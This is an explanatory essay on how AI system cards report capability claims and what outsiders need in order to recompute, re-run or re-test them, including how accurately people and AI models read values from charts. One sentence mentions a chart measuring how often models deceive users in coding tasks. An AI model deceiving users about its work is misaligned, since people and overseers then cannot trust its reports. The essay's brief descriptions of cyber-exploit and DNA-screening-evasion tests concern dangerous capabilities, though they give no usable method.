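# What AI system cards should disclose so that outsiders can reproduce capability claims

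## What is a system card, and what does it mean to reproduce a capability claim?

A system card is the document an AI developer publishes with a new model to report how it tested the model, what the model can do and what risks it carries. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, runs to more than 200 pages. It covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the models' behaviour and possible welfare, and many ordinary tests in coding, mathematics and office work. Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI publish similar documents, but *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared all five companies' documentation and found major differences in scope, depth and structure. Some of these documents are called model cards, safety cards or model reports. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical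 and biological capabilities, treats them all as one genre, and "system card" can refer to any of them.

A system card normally appears on the day of release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on November 17, the day the company launched the two models it describes. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had issued its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra instead of a full card. Anthropic publishes a system card with each model release, and it ran most of the tests in its September card in-house. Readers who want to know how capable a new model is therefore start with numbers from the company that sells it. Whether anyone else can check those numbers depends on what else the developer discloses with them.

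### From model cards to system cards

The format started out much smaller. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that every released machine-learning model come with a record of one or two pages. They were worried about uneven performance. Commercial face-recognition systems had failed disproportionately on darker-skinned women, and people discovered this only once the systems were in use. The main part of the proposed card was therefore a set of test results broken down by group and by combinations of groups, such as age and sex together. Eight other sections covered matters like intended use, test data, training data and caveats. The two sample cards each described a model with a single task, one detecting smiles in photographs and the other detecting toxic comments.

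That first list included much of what an outsider needs to check a score, such as the exact version of the model, the test data and how the developer prepared them, and the reasons for choosing a metric. It also included an exemption that developers still rely on. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card should not force a company to reveal proprietary training techniques, and they accepted that details of the training data might be impossible to give.

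The format spread fast. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, offered a writing tool and a guidebook for cards, and *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) analysed some 32,000 of them. But sections on evaluation and limitations were among those that developers most often left empty, according to the AI Research Center's *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (2026).

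The word "system" came into use because a product usually includes more than a model. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022), a proposal from Meta, used "System Cards" for documents that describe the components of a machine-learning system and how they interact. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, shows why such descriptions are needed, since the product combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model, smaller fallback models and a router that chose among them. The term has no consistent meaning, however, and Anthropic uses it for a report on a model's tests, its safeguards and the decision to release it.

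The distinction between model and system still matters when reading a score. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and differ only in their safeguards. When Fable 5.1's filters flag a request as risky, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. As a result, Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, while Mythos 5.1 shows the strongest results Anthropic has reported. A card that gave only one cybersecurity score for "the model" would be nearly meaningless, because the score depends heavily on which safeguards are in place.

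### How a test becomes a number

Suppose a developer wants to report how well a model does on a chemistry test of 200 questions, called items. Software called the harness sends the items to the model, provides any tools the test allows, such as a calculator or web search, and collects the answers for grading. The developer also has to decide how to word the prompt, how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) the model may use for reasoning, and how many attempts it gets. These choices are part of elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance.

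Suppose the model gets one attempt at each of the 200 items. It answers 124 correctly and 70 incorrectly, and on 6 it uses up its token budget before giving an answer. The item-level results are the list of all 200 outcomes. Dividing 124 by 200 gives a score of 62%. A developer who left out the 6 unfinished items would divide by 194 and report 64% for the same model.

The 200 items are also a sample of the chemistry questions the developer could have asked, and another 200 of the same kind would have produced a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of this chance error. For a simple percentage with one attempt per item and independent items, it is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200), or about 3.4 percentage points. Going roughly two standard errors either way gives a 95% confidence interval of 55% to 69%, a range built by a method that captures the true value in 95 of 100 cases.

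The developer may publish only "62%", or a chart bar that ends near 62. Readers won't see the 6 unfinished items, the token budget or the interval unless the developer publishes them too.

### Four kinds of claim

A capability claim is a statement about what a model can or cannot do. The simplest kind is a score. In its September system card, Anthropic gives Mythos 5.1 a score of 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images on which human experts averaged 0.221. Launch announcements tend to give less detail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, lists 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Anthropic ran the same test on its own model and reported three separate measures: the average number of capability milestones, out of 16, that the model reached per attempt;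 the percentage of available milestones it reached across a random three of its five attempts at each bug; and the number of runs, out of 410, in which it gained full control. On its own, "100%" could mean that a model reached every milestone or that it gained full control in every run.

A comparison between models can be wrong even when both scores are accurate. In virology, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, between Claude Opus 5 at 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 at 0.59. But Anthropic had recently updated its implementation of the test, and on the old one the two older models ranked in the reverse order, with Opus 5 at 0.59 and Mythos 5 at 0.56. Anthropic does not consider these changes in score meaningful for its risk assessment. That seems right, and by the same reasoning the ranking of the two older models means little either. To support a comparison, a developer has to show that all the models were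 tested on the same version of the test and that the gap between their scores is larger than chance would produce.

Claims about a trend describe how fast models are improving. They often rest on a capability index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. On Anthropic's index, adapted from one by the research group Epoch AI, Mythos 5.1 scores 161.98, with a 95% confidence interval of 158.20 to 169.00. Opus 5 scores 160.73 and Mythos 5 scores 159.46, with intervals that overlap heavily, so a reader cannot safely rank the three from these figures. Anthropic claims that Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, raised the trend line through all its models' scores in a single jump, and that the models since then have not made the line steeper. That conclusion depends on every point along the line and on which tests go into the index. The points also move, because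 Anthropic recalculates the whole index whenever it adds models, though it reports that the shifts stay well within the error bars. OpenAI has a similar index for its own models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's review of the November card, discusses it.

The most consequential capability claim is that a model has not reached a danger threshold. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not cross its CB-2 threshold, which a model would meet if it could substitute for the rare experts whose scarcity now limits the development of novel chemical and biological weapons. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra, billed as the larger model, at its "High" level for AI self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol below that level. Developers sometimes announce that a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's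 *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model reached the company's "Critical" level in cybersecurity.

Negative claims are harder to support than positive ones, because one success proves that a model can do something, while a failure may only mean that the testers did not elicit its best work. McCaslin and colleagues point out that readers of a card often cannot tell whether a low score reflects a limit of the model, poor elicitation or safeguards active during the test. The CB-2 judgment also depends on more than a score. On one task, designing RNA sequences, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 matched the best of 57 skilled human participants. The company still placed the model below the threshold, largely because experts who worked with it reported that it offered few new ideas and showed poor strategic judgment.

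### Recompute, re-run, re-test

Recomputing a figure means deriving it again from the developer's released results, without running the model. An outsider needs the result for each item to do this, not just the average. With a file of 200 rows from the chemistry test, anyone could recompute the 62%, see that 6 items were unfinished, and calculate the standard error. The ExploitBench figure is based on a random three of five attempts, so its file would also have to show which three were used.

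Recomputing catches arithmetic errors, mislabelled charts and undisclosed exclusions. Such errors do occur: Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and two days later corrected figures in three sections that carried the wrong model's name. Outsiders who recompute a score can check the grading only if the file includes the answers, and they must still trust that the developer ran the test as described.

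A re-run goes further. The outsider gives the same model the same test under the same settings and compares the scores. This requires the test items, the harness, the settings and access to the version of the model that the developer tested. Access is often the obstacle. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how, when outside evaluators tested Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model refused some prompts and others went to the weaker Opus 4.8. Some of the scores therefore partly reflected Opus 4.8's performance. Anthropic also tested versions the public cannot use. It ran the September cybersecurity tests on Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off, and it took several biology scores from an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, which had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, because refusals would have lowered the scores. McCaslin and colleagues concede that even a highly detailed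 card may not make every result replicable, since models, harnesses and tests can all be private.

Small errors in the stated settings can also change the result of a re-run. One of the June corrections changed the effort setting reported as Fable 5's best on a test called Vending-Bench from "max" to "high". Anyone who followed the original text would have used the wrong setting and got a lower score. The name of a test also doesn't specify which items were used. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, a chart of results on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1 at first showed scores on the public items, and Anthropic later replaced them with scores on a semi-private set. The testing firm Artificial Analysis avoids some of this confusion in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* by putting "Max, Default Fallback" in the name of the entry, which identifies the effort setting and the fallback configuration.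 Even a faithful re-run will rarely reproduce a score to the decimal, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. A difference between the two scores matters only if it is larger than their standard errors can explain.

A re-test checks the same claim with a different test. The outsider doesn't need the developer's data or harness, but has to know exactly what the developer claimed. The September card describes something close to a re-test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and tried it on three tasks METR chose. The model did very well at speeding up the training of a small language model, where progress is easy to measure, but fell short of experts in open-ended research and conceptual argument. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks,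 which fits Anthropic's claim that the model cannot replace the company's researchers. This agreement is weaker evidence than a fully independent evaluation would provide, because METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and stated that it did not aim to verify compliance with any of the company's thresholds.

An outsider would not know what result to aim for on CB-2. In its November card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic again placed the new model below the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what higher result would have changed it. The threshold for automating AI research is a little more definite. Anthropic expects a model that could fully replace its research staff to score at least 85% on CoBench, a test in which models diagnose problems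 the company's engineers once solved. But outsiders cannot run CoBench because it draws on Anthropic's internal code and messages.

None of these checks can turn a poor test into a good one. McCaslin and colleagues, who cite the CONSORT guidelines for clinical trials as a precedent, say that their standard addresses the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests. Anthropic's September card, for example, describes a test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening systems of companies that synthesise DNA. Mythos 5.1 met all five grading criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens. Anthropic adds that the automatic grading may reject approaches that would work and pass designs that would never yield a functioning virus, and that it intends to retire the test. With the full item-level results, an outsider could confirm the "1 of 10" and still have little idea whether the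 model could help anyone make a virus. Anthropic's note on the grading at least lets readers see the problem and give the score less weight.

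## How accurately can numbers be read back from a chart?

If a developer publishes a result only as a chart, an outsider has to read the numbers off the image before recomputing anything. Researchers call this plot digitization and do it routinely in medicine, psychology and biology, because a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, often needs values that the original papers show only in graphs. Nearly all the measured error rates come from those fields, and only some of those rates apply to the charts in system cards.

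### From pixels to values

Many researchers read values from charts with WebPlotDigitizer, a browser-based program. The user loads an image of the chart and calibrates each axis by clicking two points on it and typing in their printed values, such as 0 and 100. The user then clicks each data point, or the top of each bar, and the program converts the position of the click into a value. Turner, Korevaar and colleagues (2023), in *Effect estimates can be accurately calculated with data digitally extracted*, calibrated with the outermost tick marks on each axis and clicked the centre of every point.

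The conversion takes one line of arithmetic. Call the pixel positions of the two calibration marks p₁ and p₂, their values v₁ and v₂, and the position of the data point p. On a linear axis, the value of the point is

v = v₁ + (v₂ − v₁) × (p − p₁) / (p₂ − p₁)

On a logarithmic axis equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the program interpolates between the logarithms of the values:

log v = log v₁ + (log v₂ − log v₁) × (p − p₁) / (p₂ − p₁)

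This is the same as v = v₁ × (v₂ / v₁)^f, where f is the fraction (p − p₁) / (p₂ − p₁).

If a vertical axis is 400 pixels long and runs from 0 to 100, a bar that ends 248 pixels above zero shows a score of 248/400 × 100, or 62. Clicking one pixel too high when marking the top of the bar gives 62.25. This quarter-point error is the same anywhere on the axis, so it is trivial for a score of 62 but more serious for a score of 2.

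Suppose the same 400 pixels cover a logarithmic scale from 1 minute to 100 hours (6,000 minutes), as they might in a chart of how long a task takes. A height of 248 pixels now means 6,000^0.62, or about 220 minutes. Each extra pixel multiplies the value by 6,000^(1/400), or 1.022, so a one-pixel slip changes the value by about 2.2%. That is just over a second at the bottom of the axis and more than two hours at the top. Using the wrong formula causes a much larger error than a one-pixel slip. Linear interpolation on this axis would give 62 hours instead of 220 minutes.

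A calibration error affects every value read from the chart, but calibrating with the outermost tick marks reduces the effect. If the user clicks one pixel too high when marking 100, the score of 62 comes out as 61.8. If the user calibrates with 0 and 10 instead, which are only 40 pixels apart, the same mistake gives 60.5.

Higher resolution also improves accuracy, since doubling the number of pixels along an axis halves the range of values each pixel covers. In their protocol *Digitization of data from published plots v1.0*, Nilsonne and Ahnström (2023) advise downloading the largest version of the image, or zooming in on the PDF as far as the screen allows before taking a screenshot. If a PDF stores the chart in vector format, as drawing instructions instead of a grid of pixels, the position of each mark can be read from the file to about a hundredth of a pixel, without clicking on points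 in an image. Many system cards are PDFs, so it is worth checking for vector charts first.

### How close people get

The study by Turner and colleagues is one of the more informative tests because they had the original data for every graph. Four of them, with varying experience and about an hour of training, each digitized the same 43 graphs from public health research. The graphs showed an outcome over time, before and after an event such as a new law, and had a median of 40 points. Readings on the vertical axis were very accurate, with a median offset of no more than 0.3% of the range of the data for each person. The one person who kept time averaged less than four minutes per graph.

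The horizontal axis was harder to read accurately. Depending on who read the graphs, between 4 and 15 of the 43 had time points that were off by half a period or more, probably often because the tick marks did not line up with the data points. These errors hardly affected the final analysis, partly because the statistical model used only the order of the time points, not their exact positions. When the team re-estimated the effect of each event from the digitized data, every estimate fell inside the confidence interval from the original data.

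Smaller tests found similar precision. In *Contextualizing the biological relevance of standardized high‐resolution respirometry*, a study of human muscle, physiologists used WebPlotDigitizer to read 80 values from graphs in their own earlier papers and compared them with the original measurements. The average error was 0.85%. Turner and colleagues also summarise a test by Burda and colleagues, in which 15 people read two scatter plots with fewer than ten points each. Their readings differed from the original data by 0.3% to 8.92%, so even an easy plot can produce an error of several per cent.

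Error bars are harder to read accurately than the values they belong to. Van der Mierden and colleagues, whose results Turner and colleagues also report, had six people digitize 26 bar charts and two scatter plots. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement with the original data was above 0.99 for the outcomes but only above 0.92 for their standard errors. Much of this gap may arise because the same misreading is a larger fraction of a smaller quantity. The score on the 200-item chemistry test described earlier was 62, with a standard error of 3.4 points. On the 400-pixel axis, misreading by one pixel changes the score by 0.4% but the standard error by about 7%.

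The largest validation exercises come from psychology, where researchers often publish a graph for each participant and no table. Two coders using WebPlotDigitizer extracted 3,596 points from 36 graphs and agreed closely with each other. A test of a similar program, PlotDigitizer, covered 6,846 points from 15 made-up graphs and 186 published ones, on three computers, and found nearly perfect correlations. But if a miscalibrated axis made every reading two points too high, the correlation with the true values would still be exactly 1. The size of the error in points or per cent is therefore much more useful for checking a score.

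In *The development and evaluation of an online application*, Cramond, O'Mara-Eves and colleagues (2019) found that people read graphs more accurately with a click-based tool built on WebPlotDigitizer than with their usual methods. They drew 23 graphs from invented data, so that they knew every true value. Ten people read the graphs once with the tool and once with whatever method they preferred, which for most was an on-screen ruler or the measuring tool in Adobe Acrobat. A data point counted as accurate if at least 80% of participants came within a twentieth of the distance between two tick marks, which is two pixels when the ticks are 40 pixels apart. By this strict test, 41% of points were accurate with the usual methods and 70% with the new tool.

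The 70% figure probably understates what a careful reader can do. Every data point passed on half of the 20 graphs the researchers could compare. The very poor results came from a few graphs for which some participants had set the tool to the wrong graph type.

A study that compared software with estimation by eye on graphs from clinical trials found a smaller gain in accuracy. Software cut the time by 47%, but agreement with the original numbers rose only from 66% to 75% for one reader and from 69% to 73% for the other. These percentages look low beside the other results, probably because percentage agreement counts a slightly wrong reading as wrong.

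### Gross mistakes

Once someone has calibrated the axes properly, the remaining measurement error is small, and more care reduces it further. Mistakes about what the chart shows can be any size, and clicking precisely does not prevent them.

Even the trained extractors in the study by Turner and colleagues made some of these mistakes. In graphs with several lines, they sometimes digitized the wrong one and had to redo it. They also missed points, mostly in graphs that showed a line without markers. In two graphs the axis left out some of the time points, so the program's scale was wrong. The team had already excluded five other graphs because nobody could tell the individual points apart. When two points overlap completely, a reader sees only one and may not realize there are two.

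Error bars can also be misread, because they may show the standard error, the standard deviation of individual results, or a 95% confidence interval. On the 200-item chemistry test, the standard error is 3.4 points, the standard deviation is about 49 points, and a 95% confidence interval extends 6.7 points either way. If the caption does not identify the bars, a reader who measures them perfectly can still be wrong about the uncertainty by a factor of two or more.

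Medical researchers have counted such errors, though not for graphs alone. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) reviewed six studies and reported error rates of up to 50%. The 50% figure comes from a statistician's check of data that one medical research group had extracted from whole papers, including the text and tables, for its reviews. It is the share of reviews that contained errors, not the share of numbers that were wrong. About 23% of the errors were misinterpretations, such as confusing standard errors with standard deviations. All of the errors changed the summary results, but according to the people who ran the check, none changed a review's conclusions.

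In *Frequency and Type of Errors in Data Extraction Within Systematic Literature Reviews*, Rice, Roussi and colleagues (2024) measured error rates per data point, using 96,675 data points that their company had extracted from papers for eight reviews. A checker found a wrong value in 2.26% of cases, a correct value in the wrong place in 0.49%, and relevant data that the first reader had missed in 8.23%. These results also cover whole papers, so they are weak evidence of how precisely people can read a plot. But they suggest that an outsider compiling scores from a 200-page system card should worry about overlooking results at least as much as about misreading them.

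Most gross mistakes are easy to find if someone looks. Nilsonne and Ahnström recommend saving a copy of the image with the extracted points drawn on top, checking that the number of points matches the number the paper reports, and redrawing the chart from the extracted data and comparing it with the original. If the paper gives an average in the text, the reader can recompute it from the digitized values. If the same data appear in two charts, the reader can digitize both and compare the results.

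Repeating an extraction requires a record of how it was done, and few people publish one. metaDigitise, a package for the statistical language R, stores each figure with its calibration so that someone else can reopen the extraction and check it. *Advice for improving the reproducibility of data extraction in meta-analysis* (Ivimey-Cook, Noble and colleagues, 2023) examined 55 published meta-analyses that had used the package. It found that 43 shared their data in a usable format, and 24 made it easy to see which results came from text, tables or figures. Only four, or 7%, provided the figures they had read, and only two provided the calibration data needed to repeat the extraction. Practice elsewhere is unlikely to be better, since metaDigitise is designed partly to keep these records. The survey did not test how accurate metaDigitise is.

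### AI models as chart readers

Many people would now ask an AI model to turn the chart into a table. *PlotGround* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how well this works. It tested sixteen models, with their default settings, on 1,119 questions about figures from 1,066 biology preprints. Each question asked for one value, such as the height of a particular bar, and the models had only the image to work from. The researchers calculated the correct answers from data that the preprints' authors had released. An answer counted as correct if it was within 5% of the true value, or within 2% under the stricter standard.

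| Model | Within 5% | Within 2% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.1% | 60.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.5% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 47.0% | 29.3% |

The best model failed to come within 2% on more than a quarter of the questions, while the physiologists who clicked through their own graphs were off by less than 1% on average. This comparison is rough because the graphs differed. The test did not include OpenAI's GPT-6 models, and newer models may do better. But the questions were easier than much real work, because the software that wrote them mostly chose large, uncrowded marks and dropped a target when the value it read from the figure was far from the calculated one.

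Two kinds of error stood out. Models usually recognised a logarithmic axis but had trouble placing a point between its labels. One model answered 300 when the true value was about 253, a 19% error that is only a tiny distance on the page. Models also tended to report the nearest labelled tick. Eight of the sixteen models read one bar as exactly 4, the last label on the axis, although the bar plainly extended past it and its value was 4.99.

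Scores on artificial charts can be higher. In *PlotPick*, Carstensen (2026) tested nine models on 300 computer-generated charts, and they scored between 79.1% and 96.0%. The score combines the share of extracted numbers that were correct with the share of true numbers the model found, allowing a 5% error. It compares numbers without their labels, so a model could assign a value to the wrong series and still get credit. Carstensen warns that users must check every extracted value against its figure.

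*Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* (He, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that most models tested could rebuild a table's rows and columns but failed to recover accurate values when the chart did not print them. Such a table looks right because its structure is correct. The researchers also interviewed five people from finance, science and social science who had each extracted chart data for their work more than ten times. They could easily see when a value was missing from a model's output but could not tell whether the values it gave were correct, whereas with WebPlotDigitizer they could see each click on the chart.

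The problem gets worse as the number of points grows. *Losing Sight of the Image in Long Chart Extraction* (Goel, Das and Takahashi, 2026) tested five models on 175 real charts and 300 synthetic ones. On dense scatter plots, every model was less accurate near the end of its output than near the beginning. To check whether the points listed last were harder to read, the researchers mirrored the synthetic charts so that those points came first. Accuracy still fell toward the end of the output. In long outputs, the models copied earlier series, produced regular grids of points that were not in the chart, and placed points in empty areas. Asking for one series at a time is a reasonable response, although the results do not show how much it would help.

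More thinking time may not fix this. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of elementary tasks that covers much more than charts, traced 73% of wrong answers to errors in visual perception. Longer reasoning considerably improved results on text and symbols but helped little with vision. Models from different companies also often failed on the same prompts. Asking a second model to confirm a reading is therefore a weaker check than it seems, as the eight models that all answered 4 also suggest.

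*A computer vision-based approach for automatically extracting data* (Cardaras, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested an older kind of automatic method, which combines text recognition with rules for finding axes and bars, on 28 bar charts from trials of eye treatments. The system found 79.1% of the bars in the charts it recognised. Of the values it read for those bars, 81.2% were within 5% of the reference value, but only 48.6% were within 1%. The system assumes a linear axis, so on a logarithmic chart it would make the kind of error that turns 220 minutes into 62 hours. The reference values were averages of two people's readings from WebPlotDigitizer, which shows how much researchers trust careful manual readings.

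The simplest way to improve a model's accuracy is to give it the data. Zhang and colleagues had a coding agent, a model that can write and run programs, answer the same questions from either the figures or the source tables. It got 90.0% right from the figures and 97.4% from the tables, and using the tables cut the cost by 72%. While checking the questions, the researchers also found eight figures that disagreed with the data released by the same authors, which they could detect only because they had both the figures and the data.

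### Charts in system cards

If a card prints the score above each bar, readers don't need to digitize the chart. For a plain bar chart without labels, the results for human readers should apply well, because the geometry is the same whatever the bars represent. In virology, for example, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.55. If Anthropic had published those scores only as bars on a 400-pixel axis from 0 to 1, the bars would have ended 12 pixels apart. A reader who calibrated the axis carefully could tell the scores apart and recover both to within about 0.01.

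The usual 5% tolerance for judging AI models' chart readings is too loose for comparing leading models. It would accept readings of 0.552 for Mythos 5.1 and 0.577 for Opus 5, which would reverse their ranking. A 2% tolerance would prevent this, but the best model in the test by Zhang and colleagues met it only 73.8% of the time. The test used biology figures with crowded multi-panel layouts that a system card may not have, so the exact percentages may not apply. A model's reading is good enough to tell a score of 30 from one of 60, but an outsider comparing two leading models should click the points by hand.

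Logarithmic axes are a more serious concern for AI evaluations than for most of the medical graphs in these studies, because costs, token budgets and task lengths can vary by factors of a hundred or more and often need a logarithmic scale. Zhang and colleagues use one to plot accuracy against the cost of each model, though they also print both numbers in a table. None of the human studies above reports a separate error rate for logarithmic axes, but the formula gives the size of the error that a given slip would cause.

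A chart of a capability index over time may contain dozens of points, some of them overlapping. Models do worst on charts like this, and people are most likely to miss something. But the errors in time that Turner and colleagues had trouble with matter less here, because a reader can look up each plotted model's release date and correct its position.

Estimates of how accurately someone can read a system card's charts should not use the error rates from Mathes and colleagues. Their warning about standard errors and standard deviations still applies, because it depends on the caption and not on the research field.

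Unlike most medical measurements, test scores can take only certain values, which helps a reader recover them exactly. Nilsonne and Ahnström point out that when the original values can only be whole numbers, the distance from each reading to the nearest whole number shows how precise the digitization was. A score on a test with 50 items and one attempt at each must be a multiple of 2 points. On the 400-pixel axis those steps are 8 pixels apart, so a reader who knows the number of items can round to the nearest step and recover the exact number of correct answers. With 200 items the steps are 2 pixels apart, and the reader has to place each click to within a pixel. With 1,000 items, or 200 items and five attempts at each, the steps are less than half a pixel apart, and the reader cannot recover the exact count unless the image has a higher resolution or the chart is in vector format.

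## What is lost when only a chart is published?

Readers can recover the numbers plotted in a chart by carefully clicking on its points, but the image usually omits the results behind those numbers and the choices that produced them. When an outsider made forecasts from a plot of Anthropic's capability index, changes in those results or choices probably moved the forecasts much more than errors in reading the points did.

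### One bar, many datasets

*Beyond Bar and Line Graphs* (Weissgerber, Milic and colleagues, 2015) shows four different datasets that would all produce practically the same bar graph comparing two groups. In the first, the values in each group spread symmetrically around the average. In the second, one extreme value accounts for most of the apparent difference. In the third, the values form two clusters, with few near the average, and in the fourth, the groups differ in size. A researcher who saw the full data might draw a different conclusion from each dataset. The team also found bar graphs in 85.6% of the 703 papers they checked from leading physiology journals.

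An average test score can hide just as much. Suppose two models each get four attempts at each of 100 items, and both score 50%, so their bars on a chart are identical. Model A has a 50% chance of solving any item on each attempt, while Model B always solves the same 50 items and never solves the rest. If a user can try four times and keep the best answer, Model A will solve about 94 items and Model B still only 50. The standard errors also differ, at about 2.5 points for A and 5 for B, because B's score depends entirely on which items the developer happened to choose.

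In one test in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, models had to turn crashes in the Firefox 147 browser into working attacks. Each model got five attempts at each of 50 categories of crash, or 250 in all. Anthropic analysed Mythos Preview's attempts and found that almost every successful one relied on the same two bugs, which the model had reached from different starting points. Without that analysis, a tall bar on the chart could suggest that the model can exploit many different flaws.

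Anthropic then repeated the test without those two bugs. Mythos Preview still beat the older models, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than it had before. After reading some transcripts, Anthropic suspected that Sonnet 4.6 could spot the two promising bugs but not exploit them, and that it explored more widely once they were gone. The company concluded that Mythos Preview could use four distinct bugs, and Claude Opus 4.6 only one. An outsider could not have learned this from the first chart, but could have found the pattern in minutes from a file that named the bug used in each attempt.

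### What the image leaves out

A bar also doesn't show how many attempts its score is based on. In the same card, Anthropic's chart for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, compares Mythos Preview on 10 attempts per challenge with three older models on 30. The company ran only 35 of the 40 challenges because of infrastructure limits. It had also found grading errors, so some scores may not match those it published earlier. Readers know this only because Anthropic reported it in the text and the caption.

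Leaving out test items can shift a score by more than the gap between competing models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software projects. The test has 500 items, and OpenAI left out 23 that did not run reliably on its systems. GPT-5's score on the full test would have been between about 71.5% and 76.1%, depending on how many of the 23 it solved. OpenAI disclosed the omission in a note, but readers could not have detected it from the bar on the chart alone.

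A chart doesn't show the test settings either. Six days after publishing its card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic changed the description of one test from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". Anyone who re-ran the test from the original description would have cut the model off too early.

Sometimes the chart itself is wrong. During the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI showed a chart on which the older models o3, at 69.1%, and GPT-4o, at 30.8%, had bars of equal height. The part of GPT-5's bar showing its score without extended reasoning, 52.8%, was taller than both. A second chart, on how often models deceive users in coding tasks, labelled GPT-5's rate as 50.0% but drew its bar shorter than o3's, which was labelled 47.4%. The labels in the first chart were correct, but the 50.0% label in the second should have been 16.5%. Attentive viewers could see that the bars and labels didn't match,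 but they couldn't tell from the images which were right.

### What a few printed counts can restore

Medical researchers have shown how much more a chart gives away when a few numbers accompany it. Their example is the survival curve, also called a Kaplan–Meier curve, which shows what share of patients in a trial are still alive over time. The curve starts at 1 and steps down whenever a patient dies. Some patients leave the study alive or are still alive when it ends. Statisticians call these patients censored, and they cause no step. If d patients die at some moment, and n patients were under observation just before it, the height of the curve changes from S₁ to

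S₂ = S₁ × (1 − d / n)

A reader who has digitized both heights can turn this round to get the number of deaths:

d = n × (1 − S₂ / S₁)

A survival curve does not show the number of patients. Suppose the curve drops from 0.80 to 0.78, which is one fortieth of its height. That means one death if 40 patients were still under observation and ten deaths if there were 400. The two curves look alike, although the larger trial provides much stronger evidence.

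Many journals print a row of numbers below a survival curve, showing how many patients were still "at risk" at regular intervals. *Enhanced secondary analysis of survival data* (Guyot, Ades and colleagues, 2012) uses these counts to rebuild the data for individual patients. For each interval, its algorithm estimates how many patients were censored, spreads them evenly over the interval and calculates the deaths from the curve. It adjusts the estimate until the number of patients left at the end of the interval matches the next printed count. The output is a list of patients, each with a time and an outcome, which a statistician can analyse much like the original data.

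The team tested the method by comparing results from rebuilt data with those in the original papers. Survival percentages and median survival times were very accurate. Hazard ratios, which compare the death rates of two groups, were reasonably accurate only if the paper gave either the numbers at risk or the total number of deaths. A sharper image of the chart could not make up for leaving out both.

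If a system card gives the number of items and attempts, a reader can convert a bar at 62% into 124 correct answers out of 200 and, with one attempt per item, calculate a standard error. But a reader can still recover much less data from a bar chart than from a survival curve, in which each step marks the time of particular deaths. A bar combines all the items into one height, so even with the counts, a reader cannot tell which 124 items the model solved or whether a rival model solved the same ones.

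### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, condenses results much further than a bar on a chart does. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) introduced the method behind the index, and its code is public. A simple average of each model's scores would be unfair, because models are tested on different benchmarks (standard tests), some harder than others. The index therefore uses item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams.

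As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises from there. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. To climb from 20% to 80%, a model must gain about 35 index points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

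The formula flattens out near 0% and 100%, where a small difference in score implies a large difference in capability. With ARC-AGI's slope, a rise from 50% to 52% corresponds to about 0.4 index points, while a rise from 95% to 97% corresponds to about 2.5. The index can therefore measure a model precisely only if some of the benchmarks are hard enough for it. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

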